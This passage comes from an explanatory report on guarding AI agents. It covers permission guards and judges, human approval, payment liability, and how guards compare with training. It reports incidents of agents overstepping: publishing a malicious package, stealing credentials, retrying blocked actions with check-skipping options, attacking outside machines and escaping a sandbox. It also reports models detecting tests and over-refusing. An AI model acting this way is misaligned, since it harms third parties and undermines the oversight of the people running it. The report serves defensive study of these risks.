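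An independent test from April was much less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks that were deliberately unclear about what the user had permitted. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the results for 253 actions in 128 scenarios. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (about 20%). It missed so many partly because 93 of the 253 actions were file edits, which never reached the judge. Among the other 160, it still missed about 70% of the unsafe ones.

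The 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because Ji and colleagues chose cases that were hard to judge, while Anthropic's came from its employees' real sessions. But unclear requests are common in ordinary work, and the judge in auto mode tends to fail on them. Neither company presents its judge as sufficient. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends using the mode in isolated environments, and Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

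### The package that ran on 15 systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI during a security test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

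A working sandbox would have kept the package off PyPI whatever the model believed. Everyone involved assumed one was in place, so the case shows why builders should test a sandbox before relying on it. A rule that stops an agent from publishing to a public registry without a person's approval would also have applied. Such a rule is deterministic and doesn't depend on whether the agent thinks the registry is real.

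A judge that compared the action with the instructions might have been less reliable here, because it would have relied on the same false statement that the environment was a simulation. Scanning the source code would have helped little, because the test involved breaking into systems and a guard would have had to permit attack code. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour, but it had left them off to measure what the model could do.

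An installation check that rejected packages less than a day old would have blocked the package on all 15 systems. Checking whether the package existed would not have stopped it, and a vulnerability database would probably have had no entry for it. Even if a list of malicious packages had included it immediately, a computer that updates its list once a day has only about a 4% chance of updating it in a given hour.

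One of those systems could hardly have used such a rule, because it belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package's code stole the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. A scanner that has to run unknown code needs a sandbox with no valuable credentials and no unrestricted internet access. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but only after the 15 systems had run it.

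## After a block: correction, human approval and liability

When a guard blocks a tool call, the harness usually gives the model a refusal in place of the tool's result, and the agent keeps running. Suppose the guard refuses a payment of 240 to Hill Plumbing because only 100 remains under the daily cap. The agent may stop and tell the user, propose the same payment again, or pay only the remaining 100. It may also look for another way to pay the full bill, such as a company card that the guard doesn't check.

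*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a refusal. This helps when a legitimate alternative exists, but it can make things worse. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another Anthropic example, a deployment failed a safety check, so the agent repeated the command with an option that skips the check. No guard caused these two failures, but an agent may respond to a block in the same way.

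In Claude Code's auto mode, a blocked agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness hands control to the user, or ends the session if no user is available. According to Anthropic, a false block therefore usually leads to one retry instead of the loss of the whole task.

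Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get past the judge. At the 17% miss rate Anthropic measured in March, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is about 43% (1 − 0.83³) if the misses are independent. If the judge always repeats its first verdict, the chance stays at 17%.

### Testing with the agent running

In Ray's paired reruns, the strict judge removed 34 successful attacks and led to five new ones, while the lighter judge removed 29 and led to 22. The strict judge's net effect is far too large to be explained by chance, but a difference at least as large as the lighter judge's would occur by chance about 40% of the time. A test on recorded calls would have missed the 22 new attacks that succeeded under the lighter judge, making it look much better than it was.

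Ray's theory includes a rule for taking these after-effects into account. Let *p* be the probability that a call is harmful, *λ* the cost of a harmful call, and *w* the cost of blocking a legitimate one. The guard should block if

*λp* − *w*(1 − *p*) ≥ Γ,

where Γ is the expected later cost after a block minus the expected later cost after allowing the call. For example, suppose that *p* is 5%, *λ* is 100 and *w* is 1. The left side is then 5 − 0.95 = 4.05. If a block has no effect on later costs, Γ is zero and the guard should block. If a blocked agent tends to try something more dangerous, Γ might be 10, and this block would do more harm than good. In practice it would be better to lower Γ, for instance by pausing the agent after the block, than to let the suspicious call through.

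Nobody can know Γ for a real agent without running the agent. Ray therefore wants developers to report whether the agent can tell that the guard has blocked it, and to publish paired runs with and without the guard.

### Feedback instead of a refusal

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard with three verdicts: pass, block and corrective feedback. Feedback names the problem, such as a missing customer number, so the agent can revise its plan. If two retries don't solve it, the guard blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history.

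Three checks run on each proposed call: one for missing or unsuitable arguments, one for skipped steps, such as creating a calendar event without checking for conflicts, and one for redundant or irrelevant calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes all three decisions, so the checks are model judges, although the paper describes them as rule-based.

The benchmark has 580 scenarios in six areas, including email, calendars and finance. Without the guard, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of them. With the guard, it succeeded in 30 of those 151 and failed two of the 429 in which it had previously succeeded. Agents vary from run to run, so some of the 30 would have changed to successes anyway. But that variation should also turn successes into failures, and only two scenarios changed in that direction, so the guard probably caused most of the improvement.

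Four-fifths of the failures remained. Some scenarios count as failures because the final answer is wrong, and a check on tool calls may not be able to correct that. The agent's most common error was leaving out a necessary call. If it finishes without proposing another call, the guard has nothing to check.

Across six models, the guard raised overall scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Adding safety instructions to the prompt changed them by −0.3 to +5.5 points, and the guard did better for every model. However, Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and scored the results. People agreed with its scores in 56 of 60 sampled cases, but the guard and the scorer may still miss the same problems.

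### LeanGuard: proving and repairing

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, use deterministic rules to decide whether to refuse a call. Developers write the policy in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The guard allows a call only if

(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check fails to run).

Rules can also refer to earlier events. For example, a policy can allow only one change to an order, and only after the agent has looked it up. LeanGuard records each approved call before the tool runs, so an agent that gets no answer from the bank can't repeat a single-use payment while its outcome is unknown.

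The researchers prove that LeanGuard's verdicts always match the formal meaning of the policy, but they can't prove that the policy says what the company wanted. A model helped draft the rules from ordinary text, and people reviewed and corrected them.

The first test used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Five Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions. With a bare refusal, the agent learned only that the call had not gone through. With feedback, it also learned which rule the call had broken and received a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

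| Result on τ²-bench | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls stopped | None | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | Not applicable | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

The agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids when they had no guard, and none with LeanGuard, as expected of working deterministic rules. They completed fewer tasks with LeanGuard, but the drop was statistically significant only when refusals came without feedback. Feedback also reduced repeated attempts, although agents still corrected fewer than one in ten refused actions. Many of the rest had no acceptable version, so agents couldn't be expected to correct nearly all of them.

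On the second benchmark, DTap, which tests prompt injection, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and that of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents had permission only to read data, and their success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Much of the protection therefore came from forbidding every change, harmful or not. On the telephone tasks, which rarely required changes, the agents completed about 75% of legitimate tasks with or without the guard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

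LeanGuard can also search for a correction without using the model. If *x* is the refused call and *C* is a finite set of possible edits, it looks for an *x*′ in *C* such that

EditOK(*x*, *x*′) ∧ *D*(*x*′) = allow.

*D* is the guard's decision, and EditOK is a written rule about which changes preserve what the user wants. In the paper's example, an account has spent 60 of its budget of 100, and the search lowers a proposed payment from 70 to 40. Each correction comes with a proof that the policy permits it.

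Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,613 refusals, of which 252 resulted from the values in the tool call. A search for permitted corrections found one for 88 of these 252, typically in two milliseconds. Most of the corrections would have sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received them, so the test doesn't show whether they would have helped.

In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the corrected call by itself. It completed 16 of those 22 tasks, compared with 7 of the other 66. That is encouraging, but the correction may not explain the whole difference, because an agent that can find it may also be better at the rest of the task. A correction also depends on EditOK. Reducing the plumber's payment from 240 to 100 satisfies the daily cap but leaves most of the bill unpaid. A guard should generally ask before it changes an amount or a recipient.

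### Approval as a habit

A guard often has to ask a person to decide because its rules don't settle the case. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier article. A high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because nearly all the calls may be harmless. A test for carelessness has to include a harmful call and check whether people notice it.

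Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode's judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

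The testers caught only six commands that the judge missed. If they had reviewed everything the judge allowed, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, hardly better than the judge alone. People may be more careful with their own files than in a paid test, and Anthropic has a stake in the result. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Asking more often can therefore make review less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who receives five requests with one who receives hundreds and approves a harmful one out of habit. Let *r*₁ be the share of harmful actions that a fresh reviewer catches and *r*₂ the share that a tired one catches. If a filter forwards a share *g* of the harmful actions, and few enough requests that the reviewer stays fresh, it beats sending everything to a tired reviewer when

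*g* × *r*₁ > *r*₂, or *g* > *r*₂/*r*₁.

With the testers' rates, *r*₂/*r*₁ is 5/17, or about 29%, so even a filter that missed two-thirds of harmful actions would be safer than asking for approval of every action.

Some users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. In August Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with coding agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

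### What to ask and what to show

People may do better when asked fewer questions, in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants were asked to approve each action, and others only the actions a model referred to them. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

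The table shows how often participants approved some of the actions outside the task when the system asked them.

| Action outside the task | User decides everything | Model decides what to refer | User writes rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
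| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Those who decided on every action approved 94% of the necessary actions and only 40% of the others, so they were not approving out of habit. They may have differed from Anthropic's testers because the descriptions were plain, there were few decisions to make, or the actions were of a different kind.

Writing rules first gave less protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the requests that followed. Writing a rule may have made them feel safer, but Yan didn't test that explanation, and the last participants to join all went into the rule-writing group. An approval may also have been deliberate, since someone who accepts a call to the airport has in effect added it to the task.

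A guard should ask the user to approve actions that are hard to reverse and that the user can judge, such as a first payment to a new account. Asking about every file the agent reads wastes the user's attention. Reviewing plans may work better than reviewing single commands, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve.

An approval request should say what the action will do and why it needs attention. "Pay 240 to an account you have never used, taken from today's email?" gives the user a reason to call the plumber, whereas "Pay 240 to Hill Plumbing?" would hide the forgery. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user could recover from the action. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the exact call and accepts it only once, so approving a payment to one account can't authorise a payment to another.

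The user may also need options other than approving or rejecting a call. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon system in which a person can approve a call or change its parameters. A user who spots 2,400 where 240 was intended could then correct it.

For companies with several reviewers, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks and not letting them approve actions they would benefit from. It also suggests deliberate friction, which might mean having reviewers type the payment amount. Friction slows legitimate payments too, so it makes most sense for the few payments that could cause a large loss.

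### Records for a dispute

If the forged bill passes every check, the user, the bank and the company behind the agent may disagree about what went wrong. A law-firm article on Mondaq distinguishes three cases that can look alike at first. The customer's own agent may have misread its instructions, a criminal may have taken control of that agent, or a criminal's agent may have impersonated it.

A useful log needs the user's request, the agent's identity, any mandate, and the exact call. It should also record where the account number came from, the guard's decision, what the approval screen showed, and whether the payment succeeded. According to Mondaq, companies must also be able to link these records to a particular transaction, show that they are authentic, and still have them when a dispute arises. A tamper-evident chain like the one in AEGIS helps with authenticity.

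A bank or merchant could also use the approval log against the user as proof of authorisation, even though a tired user's click looks the same in the log as a careful decision. A copy of the approval screen would at least show whether the user had the information needed to spot the problem.

### Who bears the loss

Who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistaken payment depends on the payment method and is often unsettled. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. But the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American banks, warns that this limit may not apply to payments made by agents. When a consumer gives a card or payment credentials to another person, the consumer may be liable even for payments they didn't intend that person to make. If the law treats an agent the same way, the consumer may have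 to pay for its mistakes.

When a cardholder disputes a charge, the card system can take the money back from the merchant unless the merchant shows proper authorisation, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains. The law firm points out that merchants don't yet have an accepted way to prove authorisation when an agent paid. Some merchants may therefore block agents.

A cardholder who did authorise the agent may have a weaker case. Kiplinger, a personal-finance magazine, quotes Aaron Painter, head of the company Nametag, as saying banks treat such purchases as the customer's responsibility. The magazine describes American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against an agent's incorrect purchases. Visa and Mastercard have launched frameworks for agent payments, but Suresh, who works for the payment processor Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce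 liability is still being written* that it remains largely undecided who bears the loss in a dispute.

The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* says that liability is unresolved in Britain too, and that a review by the Financial Conduct Authority, the country's financial regulator, will need to address it. Cryptocurrency payments are generally final, so the payer bears the loss unless somebody chooses to compensate them, as Bankr promised to do.

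### The six banks' principles

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles for purchases by AI agents. The banks wrote that when things go wrong, "there is unclear and inefficient allocation of liability", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). The principles cover transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and the ability of different systems to work together.

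InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) reports that six banks want everyone involved in a purchase to help resolve disputes, and liability to reflect where the risk or error arose. They also want auditable records of the customer's instructions, identity and intent, which could help investigators recover money, but they want each company to receive only the data it needs. The last two aims conflict, because a full record of what the customer wanted may contain private conversations.

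The principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* reports that the banks plan another paper on how to apply them, and The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* says they will discuss proposals with policymakers. The banks have a stake in the outcome, since a rule that assigns liability by the source of the error could move losses from them to the companies that build agents.

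Even under that rule, the forged plumber's bill would be hard to settle. The wrong account number came in an email, the agent used it, the guard may have recorded its source without acting on it, and the user may have clicked "approve". Under the banks' principle, an investigator would have to weigh all four but would have no rule for dividing the 240 between them.

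## Guards compared with training the model itself

If the agent had never proposed the payment, there would be no loss to divide. Developers try to prevent such proposals with model-level measures, which are safeguards they train into the model. Training also affects actions that no guard checks, but it only changes how likely the model is to act badly. A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but it can install a guard the same day.

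### What developers train for

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers collect requests such as "wipe my former employer's server", score the model's responses and adjust the model so that safe responses become more likely. They also need harmless requests that sound similar, such as wiping a server the user owns, or the model may learn to refuse both.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation carries over only partly to its use of tools. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes pilot tests by Anthropic in which the model wrote those instructions and kept a criminal gang's accounts. Some kinds of misuse were absent or much rarer when the model only exchanged text. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective when a model operates a graphical interface.

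Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI ranks system instructions first, then instructions from the developer who builds the application, then the user's, and then text from tools. When two instructions conflict, training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. If the user asks the agent to pay the plumber and an email contains an instruction to forward tax records, the model should pay the plumber without forwarding the records.

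The model has only learned to follow this ranking, since it still receives everything in one stream of text. The ranking also covers only whom the model should obey. A forged bill with a false account number contains no instructions, so the model can pay it without breaking the ranking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and three American universities, among others, notes that false data can reach a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instructions.

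A third approach is to train the model on injection attempts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety tests of that model, describes the company's use of an automated attacker called GPT-Red for this. The training makes the model more resistant to malicious instructions while preserving its ability to complete legitimate tasks. If the training didn't aim to preserve that ability, a model could learn to ignore everything in an email, which would stop every injection but make the model useless for paying bills.

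OpenAI also trains Astra to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions in the model's input about when to stop and ask the user, such as before a purchase. This is not a guard, because nothing stops the purchase if the model fails to ask.

### How often injections still work

In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. In tests where users tried to override higher-ranked instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. These results may overstate Astra's resistance, because OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train it and to test it.

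Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, provides an outside check with a benchmark that measures how often at least one of several attacks succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the figures published with Claude Opus 5 in July, and OpenAI published its own figures in September.

| Model | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts, July figures | The same, September figures |
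|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not yet released | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | Not given |

Sol has different results in the two columns, so the two tests can't have been identical, and Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. Still, Opus 5 was probably more resistant than Astra, because their results differ by a factor of more than four, while Sol's two results differ by a factor of only 1.35.

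Single attack attempts on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed in about 3% of cases, but the measured rate was 2.0%. Attempts therefore tend to fail together, presumably because some situations are much harder to attack than others.

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With a sample of that size, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be about 2%.

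Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The card also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow certain malicious instructions. Smaller models matter too, since builders often use them for routine work. The other versions of GPT-5.6 resisted Gray Swan's attacks less well than Sol did. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

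Progress on refusing harmful users is less steady. When Anthropic tested models as agents without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. By contrast, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

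A judge faces the same trade-off between misses and false blocks. Better training can reduce both, and OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. Instructions also help. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used in Anthropic's own chat service than without them, so a builder who uses the model without them gets weaker protection.

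### What happens without an attacker

Injection rates measure only one type of risk. Yang cites earlier research suggesting that accidental harm is the most common type of incident, such as when an agent does more than it was asked and turns a harmless instruction into a destructive action. If so, injection accounts for a minority of incidents, even though its rates are the best measured.

OpenAI tested this more directly by having its models do office tasks in realistic software for email, messaging, sales and web browsing. The instructions were ambiguous, many files and contacts looked alike, and permissions were complicated, but every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often the models caused each kind of damage, with and without the confirmation policy in their input.

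| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All unintended outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it. The difference is probably due mostly to training, though the models may differ in other ways. Greater capability alone is not a good explanation, because Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, made more unauthorised transactions than either smaller version.

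The remaining failures are mostly in the money and data columns. OpenAI chose hard cases, so an ordinary user should not expect one purchase in 23 to go wrong. But a company can write a rule that holds every purchase for approval, which would apply in all of these cases, however the model interpreted its instructions.

### Trained models still overstep

Astra also stays within limits more often than Sol. OpenAI tested each model in situations where the software had refused it access or warned that a policy forbade the action. Sol tried to complete the task another way in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and the production safeguards, which were turned off for the test, would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

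In another test, each run began just after the judge in OpenAI's coding agent had denied an action. Sol tried to get past the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did. Training a model to accept refusals therefore makes a guard safer to use, because each block is less likely to lead to a new harmful attempt.

OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model was not trained on them. But the company warns that a test with no failures does not prove that a model will stay within limits elsewhere. One reason is that models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

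Outside testers have also found agents overstepping. Business Standard's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, with the models' safety classifiers off. That is about 8%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 14%. The affected runs averaged almost two unsanctioned actions each, which suggests that an agent that oversteps once may do so again.

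Newer models are not always better. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests found problems with deception and with the model staying within its authorised scope. A company that relies on a model's training has to test again whenever it changes models, but a spending cap in code works the same way with any model.

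Agents sometimes overstep because they hold false beliefs, which better values may not correct. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a hacking exercise in January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to end the task, without success. It had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it found a machine that belonged to an outside organisation.

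The model attacked the machine, took credentials from it and viewed one person's private information. In only 1% of its reasoning steps, it considered that the target might belong to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, the model always treated the machine as part of the exercise. A guard with a list of the exercise's machines would have blocked the connection without needing to determine whether the target was real.

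Anthropic says that this case is less worrying than the three it had already disclosed, because the model tried to stop, and that much of this behaviour has changed in later generations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the new model is much less likely than other recent models to act outside its boundaries or do things that are hard to reverse.

### The grid, filled in

The next two tables rate guards and training on the sixteen cases of harm, using the same invented assistant. "Strong" means the safeguard stops most cases if it is set up well, "partial" means it stops some, and "weak" means it stops few. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has tested all sixteen cases on one agent.

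Guards:

| Source of harm | Money lost or unlawfully paid | Data disclosed | Unwanted messages | Harmful code or deleted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Strong for known payees: a changed account number stands out. Weak for first payments | Strong on guarded routes: code can refuse a recipient that came from an email | Strong: a limit on recipients stops a mass mailing | Partial: a minimum package age and a sandbox help, but patterns miss new attacks |
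| Agent's mistake | Partial: a cap catches 2,400 in place of 240, but not 260 | Partial: the recipient may be approved and the file wrong | Strong for large errors: the guard can count the recipients | Partial: a rule can protect named folders, but not choose the right one among the rest |
| Agent oversteps its task | Partial: a mandate excludes the upgrade if it lists what the agent may buy | Strong for new destinations: the outside service is not on the allowlist | Weak: the manager is a familiar recipient | Partial: an ownership check works if somebody thought of it |
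| User asks for harm | Strong for listed firms: the guard looks up the payee. Weak for unlisted ones | Partial: a scanner finds access keys, but not trade secrets in ordinary prose | Weak: abuse is a matter of meaning, though a limit reduces the volume | Partial: the employer can revoke access, but the guard may not know who owns the server |

Training:

| Source of harm | Money lost or unlawfully paid | Data disclosed | Unwanted messages | Harmful code or deleted data |
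|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Partial: the model ignores most planted orders, but can't tell a false account number from a true one | Strong against known attacks: the best models rarely follow them | Strong: the planted order and the scam text are both warning signs | Weak for packages: the model can't know what somebody published this morning |
| Agent's mistake | Partial: a careful model makes fewer errors, but can't rule them out | Partial: the model can read a file before attaching it, if it thinks to | Partial: it can notice that a reply goes to a whole list | Partial: it can check a folder before deleting it |
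| Agent oversteps its task | Partial: Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of hard cases | Partial: Astra still sent out private data in 4.5% | Strong: the rate was 1.4%, and the model can judge whether a message is welcome | Partial: Astra destroyed nothing in OpenAI's office tests, but sometimes worked around warnings |
| User asks for harm | Weak: the model can't know today's sanctions list | Partial: it may recognise an employer's secrets, unless the user disguises them | Strong: the harm is in the words, which the model can judge | Partial: it can refuse an open request, but may believe a user who claims to own the server |

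Guards are most useful when the verdict depends on information the model doesn't have, such as the sanctions list, the plumber's usual account number or how much other sessions have spent today. More training would not supply this information.

Training works best when the harm is in the words themselves. A guard on the email tool can count recipients, but it needs a judge to recognise abuse, and the model writing the email is often a more capable judge than the one in the guard. Some harmful words never pass through a tool, as when a user asks for a fraud script and copies it from the chat. Yang puts such content outside the scope of AgentTrust, and a guard that checks only tool calls can't catch it. Such a guard also can't catch actions that bypass it, and for those training may be the only safeguard.

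Guards and training both do badly when each step is permitted and looks normal but the steps together do harm. Suppose a dishonest bookkeeper asks an agent to list the company's customers on Monday, to write a notice about new bank details on Tuesday, and to send it to them on Wednesday. Each request is ordinary office work, but together they may be an attempt to divert the customers' payments to the bookkeeper's own account.

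Each call looks harmless on its own, so a guard that checks one call at a time will allow it, and the model may start each day without any record of the day before. Code can still catch sequences that someone can describe in advance, for example by requiring a second person to approve any notice of new bank details. To catch other sequences, either safeguard needs the history of all three days and good enough judgement about what the user is trying to do.

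### The case for treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that training can't be the foundation of agent security, however good its results become. An operating system gives each program limited permissions and checks its requests, rather than assuming the program is harmless. The researchers want builders to treat the model the same way and assume nothing about its behaviour. The protection should then hold for any model, whether a bad action comes from an attacker, an error or a goal the developers never intended.

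For a guard to work, every request that matters has to pass through it, and the agent must not be able to alter it. The guard's policy has to come from the user, an administrator or the developer, and nothing the agent reads may add permissions to that policy.

Researchers spent years trying to train image-recognition models to resist manipulated pictures, but attackers repeatedly defeated their defences. Some researchers see the same pattern with language models, and conjecture that persistent attackers will always be able to get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

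They also analyse eleven real attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code. In all eleven, information went somewhere that an information-flow policy should have blocked, and in at least six the agent also had more permissions than it needed. The analysis shows that known principles cover these attacks. But the researchers worked backwards from successful attacks and did not build the defences, so the analysis provides no evidence on how many legitimate tasks such defences would block.

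*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a computer user who may fall for a phishing email. A well-designed system should stay secure when a user is fooled, and also when someone manipulates the model. According to the paper, building a model that fully resists manipulation is infeasible for the foreseeable future.

### Replies to the systems argument

One reply is that the newest models have become very hard to fool. In February 2026, a single injection attempt against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. By July, a single attempt from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time. These figures come from different tests and aren't directly comparable, but Gray Swan's results for successive models also suggest that newer models are harder to fool.

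This weakens the claim that attackers succeed without much more effort, though not the conjecture about persistent attackers. Gray Swan's published results come from a fixed collection of attacks and up to 15 attempts, whereas a real attacker can design new attacks for a particular model and send thousands of emails. For most users, though, the effort an attack takes matters more than whether one is possible in principle.

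A more serious difficulty for the systems view is working out what the policy should be. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent's task comes from the user's request, which is often incomplete, and the task may change along the way. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that deriving a policy from such a task is hard, partly because the agent's input also contains untrusted text.

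Somebody has to turn "don't share sensitive data" into a rule that code can apply. Existing systems usually have a language model do this and don't check the result, so the untrusted component helps write the rules that are supposed to contain it. The position paper acknowledges this and lists program-verifiable policies as an open research problem.

Tracking where data came from raises a similar problem. When a model reads ten sources and writes one paragraph, the software has to label that paragraph as possibly containing something from all ten. After a few steps, everything carries every label, and the guard must either block nearly all of it or make exceptions. One proposed solution is to measure how much each source influenced the output, but nobody can yet do this reliably.

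The comparison with operating systems also has a limit. When someone falls for a phishing email, a secure operating system protects other users and its own files, but it does not stop the victim from logging in to the bank and paying the fraudster. A forged bill poses the same problem for an agent with permission to pay bills, and only a check on the payee or better judgement by the model would help.

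Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relies on training alone, even for its best-behaved models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended, the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. But OpenAI also added monitoring to all of Astra's tool use outside the company, which it says takes significant computing power. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they take effect.

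Others doubt that guards can contain very capable models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No attacker was directing them, and some of their trained-in safeguards were off.

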